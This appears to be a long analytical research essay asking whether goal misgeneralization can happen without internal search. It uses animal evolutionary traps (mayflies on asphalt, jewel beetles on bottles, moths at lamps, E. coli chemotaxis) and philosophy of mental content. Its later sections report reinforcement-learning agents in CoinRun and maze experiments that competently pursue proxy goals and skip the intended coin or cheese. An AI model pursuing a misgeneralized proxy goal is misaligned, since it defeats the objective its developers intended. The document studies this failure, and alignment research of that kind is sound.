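The classic evidence for reflex comes from egg retrieval in birds. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, places her bill beyond the egg and rolls it back towards her. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if they took the egg away after she had begun, she still drew her bill all the way back to the nest, but without the small sideways movements that normally keep the egg on course. Contact with the egg is therefore necessary for steering but not for completing the pull.

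This shows that, while pulling, the goose does not check whether the pull is achieving anything. The experiment supports premise 1 for the movement itself but leaves open how the goose decided to make it, since a tennis player who has chosen a shot will also finish the swing if the ball suddenly disappears.

The digger wasp *Sphex*, which stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young, is an even more famous example. In the usual story, the wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow and comes out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp is said to have done this forty times. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story well known among philosophers and cognitive scientists, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless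 behaviour that looks intelligent.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the Sphex anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. In 1879 Fabre reported that one wasp repeated its inspection forty times, but wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. He treated these as exceptions. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, then tested a related wasp on three days, and it gave up the extra inspection after four, four and seven repetitions. A popular biology book of 1931 reported both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version Dennett and Hofstadter quoted, apparently used this book but left out the contrary result.

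The most thorough test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking and four did not finish for other reasons. Repeating the inspection may also be useful. Prey can become stuck if a wasp drags it in carelessly, and in another genus of digger wasp some individuals go into the burrow because they need room to turn round.

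These findings undermine the claim that the wasp is rigid, but they don't show that it plans. Its response may weaken after several repetitions, which would end the loop without any search. Endless repetition wouldn't have ruled out search either, since a chess program that meets the same position forty times may search each time and play the same move. The *Sphex* story is best taken as a warning about evidence, since it spread for decades because it made a neat point. The story of the beetle and the bottle is attractive for the same reason, and it rests on far fewer tests.

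### Does learning count as search?

Many animals adjust their behaviour according to its results without planning. Cross and colleagues use Dennett's classification to separate the possibilities. A Darwinian creature has solutions that natural selection found. A Skinnerian creature finds its own solutions by trying actions and repeating those that work. A Popperian creature tries out actions in its head before performing them. The boundaries between these types are blurred, and one animal can belong to more than one.

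*Portia* also learns by trial and error. Experimenters put spiders on a small island in a tray of water, where they could escape by leaping or swimming. The experimenters chose at random which method would succeed, then used a plastic scoop to make waves that helped the spider across or pushed it back. Spiders that succeeded usually repeated their method at the next stretch of water, and those that failed usually switched. A spider needs some record of what happened last time to do this, but it doesn't need to predict outcomes.

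Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, note that animals from nematode worms to humans learn associations. This learning can free an animal from a trap. In Australia, predators mistake introduced cane toads, which are poisonous, for food. The planigale, a small marsupial, learns to avoid toads after a dose that makes it ill. The northern quoll, another marsupial that is larger and bolder, attacks big toads and often dies at the first attempt, but trainers can teach quolls to avoid toads by feeding them small ones that contain a nauseating drug.

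If learning counts as internal search, premise 1 becomes much harder to satisfy. Hubinger and colleagues give some basis for counting it, since they class learning algorithms as optimizers, and an animal that adjusts its nerve connections after each reward seems to run such an algorithm. However, a learned response need not contain the process that produced it. When an overtrained rat presses a lever for food it now dislikes, earlier learning explains the habit, but the rat need not compare anything when it presses. Trial and error is not internal search as defined here, because the comparison must come before the action rather than after it.

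That answer is reasonable, but the argument can avoid the dispute by relying on behaviour that an animal has had no chance to learn. A turtle hatchling heads for the light when it first leaves its nest. A mayfly that lays on asphalt never finds out that her eggs have dried up, so she cannot learn from it.

### How bacteria find food

Bacteria have no nervous system, and biologists understand their steering in far more detail than any insect's. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims towards certain sugars and amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Many biologists once thought that it sensed the energy it got from them. The biologist Julius Adler tested this idea in a 1969 article, which is reproduced in Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*.

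Adler placed a thin tube of one chemical in a suspension of *E. coli*, waited an hour and counted the bacteria inside. Glucose drew about 187,000. Glycerol drew no more than an empty control would, although the bacteria can live on it. Mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to digest galactose, another sugar, still swam strongly towards it. Ordinary bacteria also followed chemicals that resembled their usual attractants but that they could hardly digest. The bacteria therefore respond to the chemical itself, whether or not it benefits them.

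A bacterium is too small to tell which side of its body has more food. It finds its way by a method called run-and-tumble, which *Chemotaxis*, an online introduction, explains in simple terms:

1. The bacterium swims forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run.
2. Receptors on its surface detect how much attractant is around it.
3. It compares this amount with the amount a moment earlier. Its memory consists of small chemical tags on the receptors, which make them less sensitive as attractant builds up, as *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell* explains.
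4. If the amount is rising, the bacterium is less likely to stop, so the run lasts longer.
5. Sooner or later it tumbles on the spot, points in a new and largely random direction, and starts another run.

The bacterium makes progress towards food by swimming for longer when it happens to be heading the right way, without ever picking a direction. Suppose that it swims at 20 micrometres a second along a line, and that half its runs happen to go towards the food. If those runs last 1.5 seconds on average and the others last 1 second, it gains 30 micrometres on an average good run and loses 20 on a bad one. Its net gain is 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres a second, about a fifth of its swimming speed. The run lengths here are invented, but the speed is realistic. Lecuit's slides include measurements from 1972 of one normal bacterium, which made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an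 average of 21 micrometres a second.

It is harder to show that bacteria misdirected in this way lose fitness. Adler's mutants had defective enzymes, whereas the argument requires a normal organism in changed surroundings. Following a chemical with little food value may also be useful. Biologist Terence Hwa's team found that the strongest attractants are poor nutrients and work best in small amounts alongside good ones, according to SIAT's *Quantitative Biology Opens Trail to Ecological Exploration, Evolutionary Prediction*. These attractants seem to act more as a cue than as food, and help a growing population spread into new territory. AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026) mentions that another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, may even move towards harmful substances, which would be closer to a trap.

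### Search in the world

One could object that the bacterium does search, since it tries one direction after another and keeps to the better ones. A distinction from *Selection vs Control*, by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, helps here. A selection process generates many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best. Only the final choice matters, so bad options do no harm beyond the effort of checking them. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world and can correct its course as it goes, but cannot undo a wrong turn.

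By this standard the bacterium is a controller. It compares two concentrations that it has already met, and it has to swim in a bad direction to find out that the direction is bad. Demski also classes a gambler's problem of learning which slot machine pays best as control, because the gambler really wins or loses on each try. Learning by reward also counts as control.

John Wentworth's *search in territory vs search in map* makes a similar distinction, based on where the options are. To find the heaviest rock in a pile, one can compare the rocks on a balance, or record their weights in a spreadsheet and search that. The procedure may be the same, but the spreadsheet is more versatile because it can be used later to answer other questions about the same rocks. *E. coli* works like the balance. Its chemical tags record only how much attractant there was a moment ago and hold no information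 about places it could swim to next.

Demski points out that the 2019 definition of an optimizer covers selection but not control, and doubts that this is obviously the right choice. Some controllers that do not search, such as plants, achieve complicated goals and seem somewhat like agents. A powerful controller might even be severely misaligned, though not through planned deception. If the definition included control, the bacterium could no longer serve as the best example for premise 1.

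The distinction is also hard to apply to animals because "control" describes how a system affects its surroundings, and a controller may have a selection process inside it. A chess program plays each real game move by move, but it picks each move by searching through many possible ones. So besides showing that a beetle steers itself towards a brown object as a missile steers towards heat, one has to know, or have good reason to infer, that no search guides the steering.

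### How secure is the verdict in each case?

The table ranks the cases by how confidently one can rule out internal search, with the most secure first.

| Behaviour | Main reason to infer no search | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* swimming towards an attractant | The known mechanism compares only present and past concentrations | A wider definition of search might include it |
| Mayfly laying eggs on asphalt | Landings follow one physical cue, and the loss of her eggs cannot teach her | The evidence comes from behaviour, not from the nervous system |
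| Turtle hatchling crawling towards a lamp | It responds to light on first leaving the nest | It has to compare light from different directions |
| Jewel beetle courting a bottle | A few visual features seem to be enough | The observations are few and include no test for planning |
| Gull or goose retrieving an egg | The goose's pull continues without the egg | The bird may compare eggs before it starts |
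| Reed warbler feeding a cuckoo | Feeding depends on open mouths and begging calls | Parents adjust their effort and may learn |

The mayfly is more useful to the argument than *E. coli* because its eggs die on the road. Its response was weaker where the cue was weaker. A direct link from cue to response would explain this pattern, so there is no need to assume planning. Similarly, a reflex could turn the hatchling until both eyes received equally bright light, and the animal would not need to predict where its crawl would end.

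The beetle ranks lower mainly because so few people have studied it. A male that stays on a bottle while ants bite him does not seem to be weighing his options, but persistence also made the *Sphex* story convincing. An experimenter could put a bottle behind a barrier, with one path that leads to it and one that does not, and see which path the male takes once the bottle is out of sight. Consistent success would count strongly against premise 1, though failure would not prove that he cannot plan, since he might have lost interest.

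A gull offered two eggs has to retrieve one first. Perhaps each egg triggers a response and the stronger response wins, in which case there is no search. Or perhaps the gull rates both eggs by size and chooses the larger, which would be a very short search with size as the proxy. Both accounts predict the same choice, so the gull's preference for giant eggs doesn't show which is right.

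## Is a misled animal pursuing a wrong goal or failing at the right one?

A mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt probably does so without internal search. To be an example of goal misgeneralization, she must also competently pursue something other than fitness (premise 3), and such pursuit must be what researchers mean by the term (premise 4). A critic can object that misled animals have the right goal and merely fail to achieve it, which is true of one famous group of them.

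### Insects at a lamp

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) found in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* that insects near a lamp rarely steer towards it, even though moths that circle one seem to want the light. The team made 477 field recordings in Costa Rica, most of them near lamps, using paired high-speed cameras to capture flight in three dimensions. The insects came from ten orders, including moths, flies, beetles and wasps. Some orbited the lamp, others climbed steeply away from it until they stalled, and some that flew over it flipped upside down and dived to the ground.

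The researchers also fixed small reflective markers to dragonflies and moths and tracked their bodies in a laboratory tent. The four kinds they studied most closely flew mainly at right angles to the direction of the lamp, with their backs tilted towards the lamp. On a scale where 1 means the back leans directly towards the lamp and −1 directly away, the four scored between 0.79 and 0.84. Dragonflies in the dark scored 0.17.

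Biologists call this tilt the dorsal light response. Throughout the evolution of insect flight, the sky has been the brightest thing in view, even at night, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region stays upright. Its wings push in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, so a lamp that tilts the body also turns the insect's path. In 300 simulated flights of five seconds each, insects with this reflex tended to stay near the lamp, while those without it moved away at a median of 1.85 metres a second. In a further field test that supports the explanation, insects flew normally beneath a white sheet lit from below, which resembled a bright sky, but tumbled and crashed over a lit sheet on the ground.

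Older explanations of why insects gather at lamps would have suited the argument better. If insects flew to a lamp the way they fly to a gap in the leaves, they would be competently pursuing a proxy for escape, but they would head straight for the lamp instead of orbiting it. If they mistook the lamp for the moon and used it as a compass, they would keep it on the same side of the body. When Fabian and colleagues switched from one lamp to another, 25 of the 37 insects that moved to the new lamp reversed the direction of their orbit, which put the lamp on the other side of the body.

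The insect at the lamp therefore loses the ability to fly level, which it needs for almost everything it does, so this is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues give a similar example in which a trained agent in a simulated world got stuck in one place after they turned its view upside down. The lamp likewise gives the insect a false sense of which way is up.

Premise 3 has to concern the behaviour of the whole animal, because almost any broken mechanism contains some part that is still competently doing the wrong thing. The insect's tilting reflex keeps its back to the brightest region as reliably as ever, so the reflex, considered alone, does competently pursue a proxy for being upright. But the same is true of a thermometer-controlled heater next to an open window, and we would normally say that the heating has failed.

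Oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies flew normally in these tests, so the result does not apply to all insects. The team also did not study attraction from a distance, though they cite an earlier experiment in which only two of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight there. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) exposed 428 wild moths to brief pulses of light and found that one cool white light increased both erratic flight and flight towards the light. Some moths may therefore fly towards a light at times, but circling is not evidence that they do.

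### Females, or brown and dimpled things?

The male jewel beetle on a bottle still has the skills to fly to an object, land on it, mount it and hold on. The dispute is about what he was trying to mount. He may want a female and mistake the bottle for one, in which case the critic will say that he has the right goal but misperceives the bottle. Or he may want anything large, shiny, brown and dimpled, in which case the bottle is what he wanted.

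In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe an imaginary mouse with the same ambiguity. It learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They argue that no general method can separate pursuit of one goal from pursuit of a slightly more detailed one. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. However the mouse responds when the cheese is changed, more than one description of its goal will still fit.

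Langosco and colleagues offer a way to separate the beetle's skills from his goal. In reinforcement learning, they write, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function, which determines what outcomes are worth reaching. By this division, the beetle's flying and mounting are capabilities, while his error about which objects are worth mounting looks more like an error about reward. They introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that might not recognize a coin in a new place and competently goes somewhere else. On their account, failing to recognize the right object can be a way of pursuing the wrong goal.

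This answers the critic only in part, because an agent can have a correct goal and a faulty detector as separate components. Someone looking for a friend at a station may hurry after a stranger in the same coat, then stop on seeing the stranger's face. They can correct the mistake because they still have the right goal. The beetle that stays on a bottle while ants bite him shows no sign of such a correction. But he may sense nothing that distinguishes the bottle from a female, so his persistence doesn't settle the matter either.

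### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, usually with a frog as the example. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet moved past it. Some signal in the frog's nervous system triggers the snap. The frog catches lead instead of food whatever the signal means, but it has made a mistake about the pellet only if the signal means "fly" rather than "small, dark, moving thing".

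Some theories try to explain what such signals mean by what they are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories make the content of a mental state depend on functions, and usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for. This allows for error. If you glimpse a crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat, the target of your mental state is the paper but its content is "cat", so the two do not match. For a beetle on a bottle, the target is the bottle. Whether he is in error depends on the content of his mental state, and on these theories that usually depends on what selection favoured.

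Jerry Fodor objected that a history of selection cannot settle which goal an animal has. In a pond where every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were the same behaviour and left the same number of descendants. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor's 1990 work and lists more than a dozen attempts to answer it, but still counts it among the objections that no one has satisfactorily met. The difficulty comes from the same condition that makes goal misgeneralization possible. When α is close to zero, the shaping environment hardly ever separates the proxy from the true goal, so the history of selection contains little evidence about which of the two was favoured.

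Fred Dretske raised the problem with an even simpler organism. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so by following it they swim away from surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. A bar magnet can lead them up into that water. We can say that their magnets wrongly indicated the way to safe water, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske thought the first kind of description was better justified when an animal could learn new cues for the same thing, because that thing would then explain its behaviour better than any one cue. A beetle with a fixed response to a few visual features would not meet this condition.

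Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answer Fodor in opposite ways. For Millikan, a signal's meaning depends on how the animal uses it. Snapping helps a frog only if food is in front of it, so the frog's signal is about food. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. A call means "leopard" if running into a tree is the appropriate response to the danger. On this account the beetle's signal means "female", since mounting is useful only if a female is there, and he has misidentified the bottle. Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, which is small, dark, moving shapes. A similar account of the beetle would make his signal mean something like "large, brown, dimpled thing", and he would be right about the bottle.

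The number of bottles that males mount doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, notes that the eyeblink reflex may fire uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out of the eye. A response can survive if it does its job in a small but important share of cases. So males could often mount bottles even if the function of their response is to find females.

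Millikan also gives a reason to doubt that "wrong belief or wrong goal?" has an answer for such an animal. She begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can direct what someone should buy or describe what they have bought. Millikan proposes that some simple representations do both at once. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that her chicks should come and eat. The call probably makes the chicks run to her directly, without their forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and inferring that they should run.

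If the beetle works like the chicks, a single state both registers a female and starts mounting. A bottle that triggers this state causes one error, which we can describe as either a false belief or a misdirected goal. Only an animal that stores beliefs and goals separately and combines them could have one right and the other wrong.

Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that this proposal, combined with the main claims of teleological theories, makes every representation both descriptive and directive, including those in human minds. Two-sided representations would then no longer set simple animals apart. But we don't need to settle what an animal's signals mean to ask whether it has separate mechanisms for recognizing an object and for valuing it. The crickets in the previous section seem to have such mechanisms, since they recognized the same odour whether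 or not they were thirsty but at first approached it only when they were. No one has reported a comparable test on jewel beetles.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Another approach is to ask which description of the animal's behaviour predicts best, rather than what the animal represents. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, while a chess program is usually easier to predict by assuming it wants to win.

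Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent if one describes it by the goal it pursues, and a device if one describes it by a rule that links inputs to outputs. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible goal g, work out how probable the observed path would be if the system were pursuing g. Weight each result by how plausible g was beforehand and add them up: A = Σ w(g) · P(path | g).
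2. Do the same for each possible device d: D = Σ w(d) · P(path | d).
3. If agents and devices were equally plausible to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D).

Langosco and colleagues use this calculation to define goal misgeneralization. A system shows it if, in the new setting, it earns little reward and A is on average larger than D. Its behaviour then fits some goal better than it fits a fixed rule, but not the intended goal. If D is larger, the failure is one of capability.

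They tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The results below are negative log probabilities, so a smaller number means the paths were more probable under that description.

| Type of path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
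| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralization. The difference between 14.1 and 30 means that the agent description made these paths about eight million times as probable as the device description did. The third row is capability failure. The device description predicts these paths slightly better, but both figures are large, so neither description predicts them well.

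The researchers generated these paths by rule, not with a trained system. In the second row, each path is the shortest route to the goal's old position. In the third, each path moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorized route, it follows that route from there. The experiment shows that the calculation can distinguish a purposeful-looking path from an aimless one, but it can't show whether anything inside a system searched for the path, because there was no system to examine.

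However, the method separates the moth from the beetle roughly as one would expect. Lower scores indicate a better fit. When Orseau and colleagues moved an object in circles for 25 steps, much as a moth orbits, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5. When an object went directly to a coloured balloon, much as a beetle flies straight to a bottle, the device description scored 18.2 and the agent description 11.3.

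### How quickly a reflex looks like an agent

The calculation may need little evidence, as a small example shows. An animal on a grid can move up, down, left or right at each step. Before we observe it, each of 100 squares is equally likely to be its goal. It then heads straight for one of them, and we assume its path fits no other goal.

To describe this animal as an agent, we have to specify which of the 100 goals it has, which takes ln 100 = 4.6 units on the scale used above. The goal then predicts every move, so the moves add nothing to the description. Suppose the only device we consider picks each move at random. Each step then adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the device description. After three steps its length is 4.2, still shorter than the goal description. After four it is 4 ln 4 = 5.5, and the goal description is shorter. The probability that the animal is an agent is now 72 per cent,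 and after ten steps it is above 99.9 per cent.

Now suppose the animal is a beetle with one reflex, which turns it towards anything brown and moves it forward. A brown object lies on the goal square. The beetle takes the same path, so after four steps it also passes as an agent, even though its reflex involves no search.

A random device is a weak competitor, though, and a better one changes the result. The devices that Orseau and colleagues used can learn from the path as it goes. With them, four identical moves in identical circumstances take about 3.6 nats to describe instead of 5.5, and the goal description doesn't become the shorter one until the seventh step. Their agents also have an unknown error rate, which lengthens the goal description. With both changes, it becomes the shorter one only at the twenty-third step. If we also include a device that always moves towards brown, and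 give it a prior probability of one in ten, its description is ln 10 = 2.3 nats long from the first step onwards, and the goal description would always be longer.

The last device is a fair description of the beetle, but it is hard to distinguish from a goal. "Move towards brown things" and "wants to reach brown things" predict the same path. Orseau and colleagues mention a thermostat as a similar borderline case. One can describe it by a rule (start heating below a certain temperature) or by a goal (keep the temperature near the setting), and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

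They acknowledge that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute. They also accept that an entirely reactive system can be easy to describe as an agent. Their example is a neural network from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching through future moves, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its numerical weights.

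Later researchers have refined the method, but it still depends on an observer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how far a system appears to optimize a given goal, instead of sorting it into one of two classes. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and also examines a system's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a goal as part of a perspective that an observer can choose to take on a system. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each measures only how well a system fits a chosen model.

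If they are right, there may be no further fact about whether the beetle "really" has a goal, but we can still test how well a stated goal predicts his behaviour. The goal "lay eggs where horizontally polarized light is strongest" predicted which test surfaces the mayflies on the Hungarian road would choose, while "lay eggs in water" did not.

### Could the animal have done the right thing?

Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If it isn't, they call the failure one of capability, even if the behavior looks purposeful. By "capable" they mean that tuning the system to do the task well would be quick compared with teaching it from scratch. They call this definition provisional.

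They illustrate it with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether any part is at night. Alice dislikes all three, and her true preferences give them weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant instead learns 1, −5 and 2, which also fits the choices it has seen because Alice's strong dislike of stops decided them. When it is given a new list, it picks an expensive night flight. This is goal misgeneralization, because someone could correct the assistant by changing two numbers. But no choice of weights would make it pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. The assistant compares flights before choosing, so it is not an example of failure without search, but we can also ask whether a misled animal already has the features it needs.

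The answer for the beetle is uncertain. If males can smell the chemicals that females are said to release, their nervous systems already have information that distinguishes a female from a bottle. A small change that gave scent more weight might then correct the error, in which case the beetle would meet the requirement. Males are also apparently uninterested in wine bottles of another brown, which suggests that a change in colour preference might work too. But if a male can't detect any difference between a female and a beer bottle, he would need a new sense or a new way of processing what he sees. By the standard of the flight example, that would make his error a capability failure.

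The mayfly is a better candidate. Females seem to respond to the degree of polarization, which is often higher for asphalt than for water, so a preference for moderate over very strong polarization might keep many of them off the road. This would change how they respond to a feature they already detect. This is conjecture, because some asphalt may match some water, and no one has bred or trained mayflies to have this preference.

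It is also unclear what should count as tuning an animal. A quoll can learn to avoid poisonous toads from one bad meal. That is quick tuning, but the ability to learn this way makes an animal harder to use for premise 1. An insect that cannot learn from its mistake is a safer example for premise 1, but it can change only through selection over generations. Such selection can reasonably count as tuning, because researchers also change a neural network from outside when they tune it. Breeding for a shifted preference over a few generations would be quick compared with evolving egg-laying from scratch.

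Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing that task well, and they apply this even to image classifiers. One classifier learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then labelled animals as wolves whenever the picture contained snow. They suggest that one can interpret this as the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, though one could equally say that the classifier misidentified huskies. By the same standard, the beetle's mistaken identification shouldn't rule out interpreting its behaviour as goal misgeneralization.

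Langosco and colleagues consider it difficult to separate goals from capabilities in classifiers. The same difficulty applies to some extent to an animal that does little more than classify an object and respond. The more an animal has to do to reach the object, the easier it is to see that its skills remain intact while its target changes. A turtle hatchling that crosses a beach towards a lamp shows this better than a frog that flicks its tongue.

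### Two meanings of "goal"

These tests all depend on what "goal" means. In the behavioural sense, a goal is whatever best predicts what a system will bring about, like Hubinger and colleagues' behavioural objective. In the structural sense, a goal is something inside the system that it uses to choose its actions, as a mesa-optimizer uses its mesa-objective.

The argument from animals works under the behavioural definition, but perhaps too easily. That definition doesn't mention search, so it allows goal misgeneralization without search. A critic can add that evidence from beetles is hardly needed to show something that follows from the definition.

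The best reply is that a definition can allow something that never happens. Every system without search might have behaved like the moth at the lamp and lost its competence as soon as its surroundings changed. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a coherent objective requires search. The mayfly is evidence on that question, because a single stable response to polarized light is enough for her to lay her eggs competently in the wrong place.

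Premise 4 is hard to defend if "goal" is meant in the structural sense. If the beetle has only a link from a brown surface to a mounting response, he has no goal that could generalize wrongly, and he pursues bottles only in a figurative sense. A defender of this view can point out that a real goal predicts much more than a reflex does. The jumping spider *Portia* will walk away from its prey to reach it by another route. If we say that the beetle "wants brown things", we can predict that he will approach a bottle he can see, but not that he will take a detour when something blocks his way. If we use the word "goal" for both animals, we may expect the beetle to be more flexible than he is.

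That is a good reason to keep the two senses apart, but it doesn't show that goal misgeneralization always requires search. If a goal is defined as an objective that guides a search, the claim is true by definition and gives us no information about animals or machines. The mayfly's eggs still dry out on the road, and we would need another name for this kind of competent, consistent and harmful failure.

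A system can also have a goal in the structural sense without search. A thermostat stores a target temperature and compares the room with it, but does not compare possible actions. The crickets' signal for the value of water may work similarly. If such an animal fell into an evolutionary trap, it could be a counterexample even for someone who thinks goal misgeneralization requires an internal goal. None of the animals in the trap studies has yet had the necessary tests.

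Looking inside a system may not quickly settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that goals are not directly encoded, because very different weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence that internal goals don't exist, since the experiment used two artificial tasks and raw weights, and they concede that the choice of classifier may have affected it. But it shows that internal goals can be hard to find, even in networks far simpler than an insect's brain.

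Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both define goal misgeneralization by what a system does, so the argument can use this behavioural sense as long as its conclusion keeps to it. The mayfly supports the claim that a system without search can reliably and skilfully do the wrong thing, but not that such a system has an objective it would find new ways to achieve.

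## Do simple reinforcement-learning agents pursue wrong goals without internal search?

The mayfly on asphalt probably does not search, but nobody can rerun its evolution with roads present. Researchers can retrain a reinforcement-learning agent under different conditions and then examine or edit the resulting network. The agents in the best-known experiments are model-free, meaning their programmers gave them neither a model of the environment nor a planner. Several of them clearly pursue wrong goals, but it is harder to establish that they do so without search, because some model-free agents have learned to plan.

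### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

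An agent that always runs right will touch some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues estimated how often this happens with a short program that chose at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right. Over 50,000 levels, their trained agent got the coin 59.1 per cent of the time and the program got it 55.5 per cent of the time. They think the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the coin was behind the agent, which jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

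The short program contains no search, so an agent doesn't need search to get about this many coins. But nobody trained the program, so it is not a case of goal misgeneralization, and it doesn't show how the trained network chooses its moves.

A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went past it far less often, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. α, the share of training environments that separate the two goals, had to rise only slightly above zero to produce this improvement.

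Retraining can also be quick. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI to produce two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one. After another 100,000 steps of training towards that goal, their agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. The standard agent was trained for 200 million steps. This suggests that the original agent was close to being able to do the intended task, which is a condition Shah and colleagues set for calling a failure goal misgeneralization.

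Another test by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on search. Their agents have two parts, an actor that chooses each move and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In a typical run, its estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the end wall. The researchers then made this wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, away from the place its critic rated highest.

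If the agent had looked ahead for states its critic rated highly, it should have stopped at the wall. It didn't, which is evidence against that kind of search, although the actor could still contain a search guided by a different objective.

### Colours, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within regions of different sizes around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, so an agent can learn to rely on a proxy even when it is an imperfect guide in training.

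In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects in three colours and four shapes. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of objects from a larger set that included a new colour and two new shapes. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted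 which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, because agents had only one goal object to reach at a time.

The proxies so far are features of the target or its location. In the keys-and-chests maze, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, the proxy is a means to the real goal. An agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent made a mistake similar to that of the beetle on the bottle, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys that the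 game displays in a corner to show what the agent is carrying.

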